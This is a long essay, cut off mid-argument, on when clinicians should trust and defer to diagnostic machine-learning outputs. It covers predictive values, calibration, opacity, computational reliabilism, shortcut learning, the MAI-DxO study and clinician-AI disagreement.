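# When clinicians should trust the diagnostic outputs of machine-learning systems, and how those outputs can be reviewed

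## What a diagnostic system tells a clinician, and what it means to trust it

Diagnostic machine-learning systems are computer programs that estimate, from a patient's scans, test results or written history, which disease the patient may have. Their developers do not write out the rules of diagnosis. They give a learning algorithm a large number of past cases, and the algorithm adjusts a model until the model's answers fit the known ones. Clinicians already use such systems to detect melanoma, sepsis, irregular heart rhythms and damage to the retina, as de Boer and Kudina (2022) note in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?*

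Suppose a physician reads a CT scan of a man's chest, finds it normal and is about to send him home. The hospital's system has processed the same scan and drawn a box around a spot in the left lung, with the number 0.62 beside it. The physician looks again and still sees an ordinary blood vessel. Nobody at the hospital can reconstruct how the system arrived at the box. The physician needs to know what the box means before deciding how much weight to give it.

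### Kinds of output

An output is whatever the system gives the clinician for one patient. The box and its number come from an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to images or regions of them. *Learning to Live with Strange Error* (Rathkopf and Heinrichs, 2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which a neural network takes an image and gives a probability for each label it was trained on. The network computes a raw score z for each label, and a final step called softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to 1. Label i receives e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all labels j. The word "probability" needs some caution because the shares cover only the labels the network was trained on. If the only labels are "normal", "nodule" and "pneumonia", the three shares will add up to 1 even when the patient has a broken rib.

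Clinicians often see only a label, because the manufacturer or the hospital has picked a threshold and the software reports every score above it as positive. The man's score of 0.62 produces a box if the threshold is 0.5, but at 0.7 it produces nothing, and the physician never learns of a possible disagreement. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. Whether the physician and the system disagree about a patient therefore depends partly on a threshold chosen before the patient arrived.

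Some systems add a heat map, which colours the regions of the image that most affected the output. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, describes a well-known weakness of these maps. They show where the important area is but not which of its features affected the output. The clinician has to infer the feature, and is likely to assume that the model used whatever a clinician would have looked for there.

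Language models, which take in and produce text, usually give a ranked list of diagnoses. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, for example, 42 orthopaedic physicians first diagnosed 40 cases unaided. They then saw a model's primary diagnosis and five alternatives for each case, with a warning that the content might be incomplete or wrong. Unless the developers attach probabilities, a physician can't tell from the list whether the first diagnosis is far ahead of the second or only slightly ahead. What counts as "right" is also ambiguous, since a researcher can give credit only when the first entry is correct or whenever the correct disease is among the six.

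### Measures of accuracy

To count outputs as right or wrong, researchers need a reference standard, a test or expert verdict that they treat as the truth. For a spot on the lung, it might be a biopsy, a year of follow-up, or the joint opinion of several radiologists. If the standard is the radiologists' opinion, correctly detecting a tumour too faint for them to see counts as an error.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease for whom the output is positive, and specificity is the share of patients without the disease for whom it is negative. Both start from the patient's true condition, which the clinician does not know. A clinician who sees a positive output needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive outputs that are correct. The negative predictive value is the corresponding share for negative outputs. Both predictive values depend on prevalence,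 which is how common the disease is among the patients the system tests.

Take a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and run 1,000 patients through it in two different places.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 1% | Prevalence 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 10 | 200 |
| Positive outputs among them | 9 | 180 |
| Patients without the disease | 990 | 800 |
| Positive outputs among them | 99 | 80 |
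| Positive outputs that are right | 9 of 108, about 8% | 180 of 260, about 69% |

The system is the same in both columns. At 1% prevalence, healthy patients are so numerous that the tenth of them wrongly flagged outnumber the nine-tenths of sick patients correctly flagged. The same result follows from odds, because a positive output multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. At 1% prevalence, odds of 1 to 99 become 9 to 99, and at 20%, odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4. Negative outputs are less reliable at the higher prevalence, where 20 in 740 are wrong, compared with only one in 892 at 1%.

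A physician who knows only that a system is "90% accurate" cannot say how likely a box it draws on a scan is to mark a real tumour. That also depends on how likely the patient was to have a tumour before the scan, which is much higher for a man who has smoked for forty years and is coughing up blood than for one who came for a routine check.

A diagnostic system is well calibrated if its scores match how often patients have the disease, so that about 62% of patients who score near 0.62 have it. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones. In a group where 20% of patients have the disease, a program that gave everyone a score of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't help a clinician identify who was ill. Calibration also depends on the patient population. Scores that match the frequencies in a specialist clinic will generally be too high in a screening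 programme, where far fewer people are ill.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs distinguish reliability, roughly how often a model classifies correctly on a given body of test data, from robustness, how well that performance holds up when the data change. Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, shows why robustness matters. According to de Boer and Kudina, IBM trained it on data from a single New York hospital with mostly affluent patients. Oncologists in Taiwan found that its recommendations leaned towards American prescribing habits, whereas they often gave their own patients lower doses to limit side effects. They had to reinterpret the advice critically, and the system did not save the time and money it was supposed to save.

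### Opacity

The Taiwanese oncologists could recognise the mismatch because they knew how they dosed their own patients. The physician with the CT scan has less to go on. A system is opaque when its users, and often its developers, cannot trace how it reached its output. A deep neural network gets from image to label through so many small numerical steps that someone who read every one would still not learn why it boxed one spot and not the one beside it.

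An opaque system can be very accurate, and Holm observes that the most accurate models tend to be opaque. But opacity takes away a way of checking the output. When a colleague says "there is a nodule behind the vessel", the physician can look behind the vessel. A box drawn on the image without explanation shows where to look but gives no reason the physician can check. De Boer and Kudina add that using the system only in a supporting role does not remove the difficulty, since the output still influences how the clinician interprets the patient's condition.

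### What "trust" runs together

The question of whether a physician should trust a diagnostic system can mean at least three things: whether the output is probably true, whether that physician is justified in believing it given what they know, or whether acting on it is right.

A belief can be probably true without being justified. Suppose that 95% of the system's positive outputs are right, but a physician who has never seen any evidence of its record accepts one because it came from a computer. The physician is probably right but has no good reason for the belief. A related habit is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion when one's own evidence points the other way. A justified belief can also be false. A physician who accepts the system's positive outputs after studying its record carefully will still be wrong about one in twenty of those patients.

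Philosophers disagree about what would justify the belief. Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who judges a patient eligible for chemotherapy while a system classifies the patient as ineligible. The oncologist has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases and the system in 990. If justification depends only on track record, the system's verdict is better justified. Reliabilism takes this position, holding that a belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly yields true beliefs. Computational reliabilism adapts this view to algorithms. Rathkopf and Heinrichs doubt that counting errors is enough to decide which verdict is better justified, because a machine's errors can be of a different kind from a human expert's.

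Whether to act on an output also depends on what is at stake. Let p be the probability that the man has a tumour, and suppose that leaving a tumour unexamined is twenty times as bad as ordering a needless follow-up scan. The scan is then worth ordering when 20p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/21, about 5%. If the system is the one in the table and the man belongs to the 1% group, the box has about an 8% chance of being right, so the physician should order the scan even while thinking the output is probably wrong. But a 69% chance would be a poor reason to remove part of a lung without a biopsy.

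Holm discusses a case from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The clinician may have good grounds to think the ranking is correct, since others have validated the system. But the clinician cannot tell the patient why this treatment is expected to give better results than a less drastic one, and she needs that information to make an informed choice. Holm also argues more generally that treatment decisions rest partly on values. A patient may refuse an effective therapy because it would end an activity that matters greatly to her, a reason that no statistical output contains, however accurate it is.

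### Reliance and trust in people

"Trust" has a further sense that applies to relations between people. In Rathkopf and Heinrichs's example, someone who lends a car estimates that the borrower will probably look after it, and also presumes that the borrower wants to, for reasons that are not purely selfish. Some philosophers hold that this presumption of goodwill is what makes trust more than prediction. Others think the difference is that people who receive trust become more willing to give it. A CT classifier has no goodwill towards the patient and does not come to trust the physician in return.

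A third account of trust does apply to objects. The philosopher Thi Nguyen describes trust as an unquestioning attitude, like that of a climber who stops thinking about the rope. Rathkopf and Heinrichs accept that people can take this attitude toward a machine, but argue that nobody responsible for a diagnostic system should. They would rather people place such trust in the institutions that regulate the technology, and they warn against confusing this with trust in the technology itself, just as one shouldn't confuse trusting a prison system with trusting a prisoner.

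Most of the debate about diagnostic systems does not need the concept of goodwill. Holm argues that the question posed as one of trust is usually whether clinicians are justified in using the output of an opaque but accurate system. The useful term for this is reliance, which means using an output because one expects it to be right, without attributing motives to the system. Epistemic trust, in the narrow sense of taking an output as a good reason to believe its content, does not involve attributing motives either. A clinician can have one without the other. For example, a physician who orders a follow-up scan because the system reports an 8% chance of a tumour takes the output seriously as evidence but does not believe that there is a tumour.

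### The MAI-DxO study

Physicians lost little by ignoring diagnostic systems as long as the systems did worse than they did, but it is no longer safe to assume that they do worse. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft's *Building Medical Superintelligence* announced a study in *Science* of the company's system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO). The system uses a language model to simulate a panel of physicians with different approaches who work on a case together, a design Microsoft had already presented in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the system first selects questions about the patient's history and physical examination, then selects tests to order, and revises its working hypotheses after each result.

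EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Generalist physicians reached it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they could not. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The gap shrinks from 47 points to 33 on the more typical cases but remains large. If it carried over to clinical practice, a generalist who disagreed with the system would be wrong more often than not. The system would also be wrong about roughly one patient in six, and a clinician could not tell from the overall score which patients those were.

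It is uncertain whether the gap does carry over, because the patients were simulated. The preprint, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), explains that both the physicians and the system start from a short summary and must request every further finding from a second language model, the Gatekeeper, which has the full case. If the published case lacks a test result, the Gatekeeper makes one up, and neither the physicians nor the system can tell which results are real. The task is harder and more realistic than the multiple-choice examinations used in earlier comparisons. Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health unit, told Reuters of those examinations that "no patient ever came to see me with a nice summary". Still, the Gatekeeper gives every answer in clear written text, so nobody has to notice that a patient looks grey or coax a history out of someone who is confused or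 embarrassed.

The choice of cases also matters. Medical journals publish cases in which the patient had something unusual that was eventually diagnosed. A set of such cases contains no healthy people, so it cannot show how often the system would diagnose a rare disease in a patient with a passing virus. The 83% is therefore closer to a sensitivity than to a predictive value. EconoTimes points out that the physicians in the comparison worked alone. The study did not include specialist teams, and it did not measure quality of treatment or patient outcomes. It also compared physicians against the system, so it does not show how well physicians perform when they can see the system's output.

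In April 2026, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston published a different study in *Science*, reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). They gave an OpenAI model real cases from the hospital's emergency department and graded its diagnoses at three points between triage and admission. The model matched and often outperformed doctors. The hospital had already treated the patients, so its diagnoses did not affect their care. Microsoft now plans a study at the same hospital in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO directly, while physicians assess them independently.

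## Whether a reliable system can be believed without being understood

Before believing that a box drawn by a machine-learning system on a CT scan marks a tumour, a physician could ask for an explanation of how the system arrived at it, or for evidence that the system's boxes are usually right. Philosophers disagree about which of these justifies belief. If evidence of reliability is enough, not understanding how the system works is no reason by itself to disbelieve its output.

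### Two definitions of justified belief

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, defines both positions and defends the second. Under the first, transparency, a person is justified in believing an output when the path through the algorithm that led to it has been revealed, directly or indirectly, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. Under the second, computational reliabilism, a person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm gives true outputs most of the time, and people must have specified, coded and maintained it to that end using what Durán calls reliability indicators. An indicator is any test, method, skill or scientific practice that gives reason to think the system reliable.

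In practice, transparency often means running another program. One such program, LIME, fits a simple model that imitates the complex one for cases similar to a single patient's. If the complex model predicts flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. The appeal is that a physician can compare this list with what is already known about flu.

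### London's argument from medicine

Doctors have often used treatments without understanding how they work. Physicians prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before pharmacologists worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, reconstructs an argument that the ethicist Alex John London based on this feature of medicine in 2019. London described medical knowledge as "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque". Clinicians know that a drug is associated with improvement, but they often cannot derive this from a theory, and the mechanism may be unknown. They therefore rely on randomised controlled trials, which assign patients by chance to the drug or to a comparison treatment and can show that a drug works without showing how. On London's argument, machine-learning systems have the same three features, so if testing can justify reliance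 on a drug, it should be able to justify reliance on a system.

The argument challenges anyone who demands a known mechanism for software but not for drugs, but it does not establish that trials will work as well for software. Ratti and Zuchowski point out that the three features do not imply that trials are effective, and that we know from experience that they are effective for drugs. Diagnostic errors can also be harder to notice than a drug's failure. A physician can often see within weeks that a drug is not helping and stop it, but if software wrongly labels a scan normal, the mistake may not become apparent until the tumour has grown.

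### The regress of explanations

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that transparency cannot establish that an algorithm should be trusted. Suppose that algorithm A sorts skin lesions into melanomas, other cancers and harmless moles, and that a second algorithm, P, explains A's outputs by the size, shape and colour of the lesion. P may leave out variables that mattered to A, or group cases in a misleading way, even if it the user finds its heat map or decision tree appealing and takes it to show how A works. The user therefore needs a reason to believe P, and a third algorithm that explains P would raise the same question. If the user accepts P because it has proved reliable, it is hard to see why reliability was not a good enough reason to accept A.

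The regress arises only when one algorithm explains another. If a checklist gives two points for age over 65 and one for fever, its rules are the explanation. Durán and Jongsma accept that some algorithms follow well-understood rules, but they suspect that restricting medicine to these would defeat the purpose of using AI. This argument about usefulness leaves open whether clinicians have better grounds for believing a readable system when it is about as accurate as an opaque one.

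Their position on transparency is also less settled than one would expect from their main argument. They say that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, yet they propose it as an additional reliability indicator and at one point call it necessary, though not sufficient. It is easier to defend the view that insight into how a system works is one piece of evidence among several. Experiments are needed to determine whether explanations help clinicians notice wrong outputs.

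### Three types of reliability indicator

Durán and Jongsma took four indicators from earlier work on computer simulations: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. Verification compares a program's results with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data. In a later chapter, Durán gives a longer list of indicators, deliberately left open, and sorts them into three types.

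*Technical performance* covers error rates, the handling of data, tests on unfamiliar cases, and maintenance. Developers of a system that predicts how a patient's disease will progress can compare its predictions with the records of earlier patients who had the same form of the disease. Durán's example of failure is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software errors gave patients overdoses. Its makers had tested the software poorly, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup mechanism to prevent an overdose. An inspector could have found all three faults without tracing how the machine calculated a patient's dose.

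*Computer-based scientific practice* concerns how well a system incorporates scientific knowledge, and the expertise of the people who put it there. A BenevolentAI system searched existing drugs for a Covid-19 treatment, using a graph of known relations between diseases, genes and drugs, and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug. Durán imagines a second system that finds the same drug from patterns in data alone, and argues that researchers would have less reason to believe it until clinical trials had supported its answer. Built-in knowledge can also be specific to one place. Durán suspects that this is why Watson for Oncology succeeded in the United States but ran into difficulties in South Korea and Denmark, where only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis.

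The third type, *the social construction of reliability*, consists of the debates, replications and further tests through which a community accepts or rejects a system. Durán's clearest medical case is a neural network that predicted the risk from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low-risk, and in the data they were, because hospitals treated them more intensively. Physicians had assumed that the predictions compared patients who received the same care. A physician who sent an asthmatic patient home because of a low score would have withheld the treatment that made the score low. Durán concludes that even good performance and sound scientific practice together are not enough without scrutiny by the people who will use the outputs.

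But the pneumonia case also supports transparency. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern in models whose rules a person could read. Physicians might eventually have found it by arguing over the network's outputs, but reading the rule was quicker and put no patient at risk.

Durán acknowledges that computational reliabilism does not settle how to rank the indicators or what to do when they conflict. If a system has excellent test results but little basis in medical knowledge, and specialists are divided about it, a hospital can use the theory to decide what to examine but not whether to trust the system.

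### The face classifier

Durán argues that counting a system's correct answers is not enough, using the example of a classifier that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016. They trained a neural network to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal" using more than 1,850 identity photographs. About 1,120 showed people without criminal convictions, and the rest showed people whom courts had convicted or police were seeking. The network's area under the ROC curve was 0.954. Strictly, this means that in about 95% of pairs made up of one person from each group, the network gave the "criminal" the higher score. Durán treats it as being right about 95% of the time.

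Wu and Zhang also checked that the network had not memorised the photographs. When they assigned the labels at random and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 48%, about chance level. They then announced a "law of normality for faces of non-criminals".

According to Durán, no one could be justified in believing, on this basis, that a particular person is a criminal. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and the network was given nothing from psychology, sociology or law that would connect the curvature of a mouth with a crime. Developers can also raise accuracy through their choice of data and settings. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move.

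A simpler reliabilist could agree with Durán about the classifier without accepting that reliability is more than accuracy. They would say that the network was accurate on one collection of photographs but would probably do much worse on the general public, and Durán also doubts that its accuracy would carry over. The missing connection to science would then be evidence that the accuracy will not last, but such a connection would not be a separate requirement for reliability. Durán's second definition leaves it somewhat unclear which reading is right, because it defines a reliable algorithm by its true outputs and then adds the indicators as the means of getting them.

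The two readings usually lead to the same advice for clinicians, which is to distrust a high score that nothing in medicine helps to explain. How much to distrust it depends on the reference standard. A biopsy can show whether a spot on the lung was cancer, regardless of the classifier's output. But when the definition of a condition is disputed, 95% agreement with the labels may show only that the system has learned one side's definition.

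### The range of cases

Saying that a system's outputs are true most of the time means little without specifying which cases count. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, notes that if 2% of patients have a disease, any model that rarely detects it will usually be right. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be right for 98% of patients but miss every sick one. Its overall reliability would be no reason to believe that a particular patient was well.

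When the physician accepts the box on the CT scan, the process behind that belief can be described as trusting this system, trusting its positive outputs, or trusting its positive outputs about small spots beside blood vessels in smokers. Each of these processes has its own success rate, and epistemologists call the difficulty of choosing among them the generality problem. Even after one process is chosen, its reliability depends on the range of inputs considered. If that range includes every possible image, even random static, almost any classifier will count as unreliable. If it includes only this scan, reliability is either 100% or 0%, and "justified" means no more than "true".

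A sensible range lies in between. It would contain scans similar to this one on which the system either marked a nodule or missed one. People would have to choose the range before looking at the results, because otherwise they could choose one that included only the system's successes.

The more closely past cases must resemble the patient, the fewer there are to judge the system by. Suppose a hospital has checked 1,000 outputs, but only 12 were for patients like the one being diagnosed, and 11 of those 12 were right. That is 92%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to nearly 100%. The physician has to choose between a precise estimate for patients in general and an imprecise one for patients like this one.

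Durán leaves the choice of range to the experts in each field, but does give a rule for changed conditions. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* illustrates it with face recognition during the pandemic. A program tested on uncovered faces may fail on people in surgical masks. Users should then suspend their judgement that it is reliable until the old conditions return or someone adapts the program. A hospital that replaces its CT scanner could apply the same rule.

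### Rare but grave errors

The same article answers an objection from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who argued that the kind of error matters as well as the number. If a system classified 9,999 scans correctly and then labelled a fist-sized tumour as normal, its error rate would hardly change, but a radiologist would reasonably wonder what the system had been detecting. Humphreys called such mistakes "statistically insignificant but serious errors" and held that even one can be reason to stop regarding an algorithm as reliable.

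Durán replies that serious errors came from indicators that were inadequate, incorrect or missing. Face masks made an indicator inadequate, and the criminal-face classifier relied on an incorrect one. An indicator was missing for NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. It wrongly flagged a patient, Kathryn, because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name, a possibility that nobody assessing the system had considered.

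The remedy for an error depends on its cause. If the error was random, users may treat it as bad luck and keep their opinion of the system. Durán's test is to run the algorithm again under similar conditions, since a repeat of the same grave error suggests a systematic flaw. For incorrect indicators, an "anti-defeat clause" allows people to rely on an indicator until a better one becomes available that would make them give up the belief. If an indicator is missing, the relevant community has to examine the outputs and, if necessary, overrule earlier assessments.

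The repetition test has limited use in diagnosis. Many image classifiers give the same output every time they process the same scan, so their errors nearly always repeat. The test separates computing glitches from other errors, but most diagnostic errors are not glitches. Community review is more promising, but it usually begins after a patient has been harmed. Durán calls it a partial return to a human-centred theory of knowledge. He would reserve it for critical outputs, because checking every output would defeat the purpose of the system, but someone still has to recognise which outputs are critical before acting on them.

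Durán makes a stronger point in suspecting that Humphreys asks for more than any theory of knowledge can provide. If one terrible mistake were always enough to end reliance, hospitals would also have to stop relying on their radiologists.

### Outputs that are right by luck

A reliable system can also be right for a bad reason. Vandenburgh discusses a model for detecting Covid-19 on chest X-rays, based on work by DeGrave and colleagues. The images of patients with and without Covid came from different public collections, which differed in details such as the space above the patient's shoulders, and the model learned to use those details. When it correctly labels a patient as infected because of that space, the physician's belief is true by luck, even if the process that produced it has a good record. Vandenburgh compares this to reading the correct time from a stopped clock.

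Many philosophers hold that such beliefs fall short of knowledge. One explanation is the safety condition, under which a person knows something only if the belief could not easily have been wrong, meaning that it is true in all similar situations in which the person would still hold it. DeGrave and colleagues tested something close to this by generating images that combined healthy lungs with background features from Covid patients, and the model did worse on them. Safety also depends on the setting. If a model cannot tell SARS from Covid, its Covid outputs may be safe in a hospital that never sees SARS, but even its correct ones may be unsafe in a hospital that often does.

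A model can be safe even if irrelevant features affect its calculations. Let x be 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and let y be an irrelevant feature, also 1 or 0. In Vandenburgh's example, the model computes z = x + 0.3xy and reports disease when z is above 0.5. For a sick patient z is 1 or 1.3, and for a healthy one it is 0. An explanation program could correctly report that y affected z, yet y never changes the diagnosis. A heat map that highlights areas outside the lungs is therefore a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that the model is unsafe.

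Reliabilists can reply that shortcuts matter only when they reduce accuracy in use. Shortcuts often will, because backgrounds differ between hospitals, and a well-chosen range of test cases would reveal the problem. The remaining disagreement is about whether clinicians need knowledge at all. Vandenburgh thinks they need it to stop inquiring and act on an output without further checks. That seems right for a physician about to close a case as "normal", but it is too strict for one who orders a follow-up scan because of an 8% risk, since that physician is still inquiring.

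### What a busy clinician can find out

Reliabilism usually allows a person's belief to be justified even if they can't say why it is. *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* (Smart, James and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bird-watchers who both correctly identify a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, while the expert recognises the bird but can't describe the mental process involved. Only the expert is justified. The paper compares a well-trained classifier to the expert, but the physician is more like a third person who hears both bird-watchers and has to find out which one is the expert.

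Durán's second definition, read literally, makes justification too easy. A physician who accepts outputs merely because they come from a computer would be justified whenever the computer happened to be reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that a theory meant to guide action must require more, and they note that the original version of computational reliabilism required people to give reasons for thinking a process reliable. They propose three changes.

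One proposal is to assess the person and the system together, because the belief someone forms depends partly on how they interpret the output. A label marked "100%" may mislead a novice but not a user who knows when such scores are too high. The same output can therefore lead to a justified belief in one clinician and an unjustified one in another.

They also want the required level of reliability to rise with the moral stakes. Many philosophers dispute this because they think evidence alone determines whether a belief is justified. These philosophers can still hold that the stakes determine what a physician should do, as in the earlier calculation about the follow-up scan.

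Most users don't have time to examine the indicators themselves, so the third change Schmidt and Blatt want is for independent certifiers to do it for them. Developers would have to give the certifiers a "construction model" listing the main components, the design choices, the problems they expect and what they have done about them. This would bring back a limited kind of transparency, for specialists. Hospitals would also depend less on developers' own figures, which outside tests sometimes fail to confirm, as they did for a widely used sepsis model from the software company Epic. But a certificate covers only the version and conditions that the certifier examined, so someone at the hospital still has to check that they match the hospital's own.

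In *Response to our reviewers*, a reply to commentaries on their article, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that physicians should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure. They agree with Lang, one of the commentators, that physicians need not also be programmers. With this minimum understanding, a physician could notice that the patient moved during the scan, but could not detect a shortcut like the one in the Covid model.

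### Testing systems as hospitals test drugs

Ratti and Zuchowski build on London's comparison to propose what the indicators should record. They start from the view of London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman that drug research produces information as well as drugs. A molecule works only at certain doses, on certain schedules and in certain patients, and research gradually finds the limits beyond which it stops being useful. Kimmelman and London call this set of conditions an intervention ensemble.

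The counterpart for software is a "learning ensemble" with three parts. The first describes the boundaries within which the system works, including its intended users, its hardware and software, and the source and quality of its data. The second gives the performance measures and the reasons for choosing them. The third gives the system's purpose and the evidence that it can achieve it. Ratti and Zuchowski draw these parts from existing guidelines for reporting medical AI research, so researchers are already supposed to publish much of this information.

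They distinguish two meanings of "a reliable system". Ensemble-reliability means that the system works under the conditions its developers specified, and use-reliability means that it will work somewhere new. The CT system may have only the first if its developers tested it on referred patients but the hospital uses it for routine checks. Given a good description of the specified conditions, the physician or a colleague can compare them with the hospital's, much as a prescriber checks whether a patient resembles those in a drug's trials.

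Trials of this kind also meet Schmidt and Blatt's first demand if they test clinicians using the system. A Swedish trial, for example, assigned about 80,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists or by one radiologist with AI support. But a developer can retrain a model overnight, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same. Ratti and Zuchowski want the ensemble to record any continuing retraining, but such a record does not show that the earlier results still hold.

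### From justified belief to justified action

Durán and Jongsma hold that a justified belief in a system's output is necessary but not sufficient for acting on it. For example, a system may correctly detect that a premature baby has a raised risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once, accepting the risk of side effects in a baby who may never become infected. Others would wait for the first symptoms, accepting the risk of treating an infection too late. Both groups can accept the output and say that they are putting safety first, so more evidence of the system's reliability would not settle which risk to take.

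Both groups need good reason to believe only that the baby's risk of developing sepsis is about as high as the output indicates, not that the baby will develop it.

Smart and colleagues similarly argue that, in high-stakes uses, reliability can justify believing an output, but moral justification requires a "wrapper" of human processes around it. Durán and Jongsma also want physicians to remain involved and to discuss the options with patients. They argue that opacity neither prevents this nor relieves physicians of responsibility, since physicians already answer for their use of MRI scanners even though they could not fully explain how the scanners work.

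Belief and action are harder to separate inside the software. If the sepsis system shows only an alarm, whoever set its threshold has already weighed missed infections against needless antibiotics. A physician who takes the alarm as a plain statement of fact adopts their judgement. Showing the estimated risk would leave more of the decision to the physician and the parents.

In response to the commentaries, Durán and Jongsma clarified their theory more than they changed it. They accepted a suggestion that estimates of a system's uncertainty could serve as another indicator, but only in combination with others, and they stressed that their list of indicators was not meant to be complete or ranked. They also agreed with commentators that how much weight an opaque system's output should have in treatment decisions is still an open question.

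## How much weight an output should get against the clinician's own judgement

A diagnostic system that a physician has good reason to consider reliable may still contradict the physician's own diagnosis. Suppose the hospital has tested the system thoroughly on patients similar to the man whose chest scan looks normal to the physician but has a box on it. The physician could accept the output, keep their own reading, or give some weight to both. The choice depends on how much more often the system is right than the physician, and on whether the physician has information the system did not receive.

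### Two equally confident verdicts

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens described a much-discussed version of this problem in 2020. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) recounts their case, in which a dermatologist makes one diagnosis and an algorithm gives another with similar confidence. The dermatologist could ask a colleague what they had noticed about the lesion, but cannot ask the algorithm. In a passage that Funer (2022) quotes in *The Deception of Certainty*, Grote and Berens wonder whether the dermatologist should wake a superior, or whether the superior would have a right to be angry because the algorithm had already given a clear diagnosis.

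A peer disagreement, in philosophy, is one between people equally well placed to judge the same question. Some philosophers hold that each peer should give the other's verdict as much weight as their own, which would leave the dermatologist undecided between the two diagnoses. Others hold that the dermatologist may keep their own diagnosis. Neither view helps much here, because the dermatologist does not know whether the algorithm is a peer. Their matching confidence is poor evidence that it is, since a network's score of 0.8 and a dermatologist's feeling of being 80% sure can correspond to very different error rates.

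Grote and Berens hesitantly call deference to the algorithm a reasonable choice, because its developers probably trained and validated it on the opinions of several experts. That is fairly weak evidence, since an algorithm that learns from experts' labels also learns any mistakes those experts share. Testing it against biopsies would give the dermatologist better evidence.

### A duty to follow the better source

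Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, compare relying on a system that outperforms physicians to relying on a human expert. A general practitioner who is unsure about an MRI image should adopt the opinion an expert would form, because the expert knows more, makes fewer mistakes and predicts better. If a system outperforms the expert in all these respects, the expert should defer to the system in the same way. Physicians would therefore have a duty, other things being equal, to align their verdicts with the system's.

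Bjerring and Busch assume that such systems will exist, and they cite some early signs. One is a program that recommended referrals for eye disease with an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best retina specialists in the study. They acknowledge that the gap between the program and the clinicians shrank considerably once the clinicians could also see the patients' histories and notes, but they set this aside because they expect future systems to have more information than any clinician. Physicians today still have to take the effect of this extra information into account, because much of what they learn from a patient never reaches the software.

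A physician could be excused from the duty to follow the system for two reasons that Bjerring and Busch mention. Physicians may have practical know-how that nobody can encode, and patients may have a right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues object to the word "excused" because it treats a trained eye as grounds for leniency rather than a source of evidence. Their objection seems right when the physician has examined the patient and the system has processed only an image.

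Bjerring and Busch themselves worry that the duty conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which physician and patient share information and decide together. The conflict arises in diagnosis as well as in their example of the ranked cancer treatments. They imagine a system that gives a patient, Mary, a 92% risk of an aggressive breast cancer, using hundreds of variables that no researcher can connect with the disease. If she asks why her risk is so high, her physician can tell her little except that the system is very accurate.

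Bjerring and Busch answer London's comparison with unexplained drugs by saying that a physician can at least tell the patient who took part in a drug's trials and how large the effect was. But a physician could give Mary similar information about a well-tested system, including how many women like her were in the test data and how many of those who scored about 92% went on to develop cancer. She cannot find out which facts about her raise the risk, or whether changing any of them would lower it. This loss is real, but smaller than having no information on which to base a decision.

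### Preemption and the track-record argument

Even if physicians should align with a better system, it is not obvious what they should do with their own reasons. On one view, called preemption, an authority's verdict replaces those reasons. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends this view for human authorities, and Arnon Keren defends a related one. In a passage that Pozzi and colleagues quote, Keren says that someone with authority on a question gives us a reason to believe their answer and a reason to disregard any other evidence we have about it. For example, a patient who learns from a pathologist that a mole is benign sets aside their own hunch that it looked bad, rather than averaging the two.

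Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, formulates the same view for machines. Lange thinks some AI systems could be epistemic authorities, meaning sources in a much better position than the user to know the answer in some domain. Under "AI preemptionism", the output of such a system replaces the user's own reasons for and against a diagnosis.

The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which runs as follows:

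1. The authority is right more often than the user.
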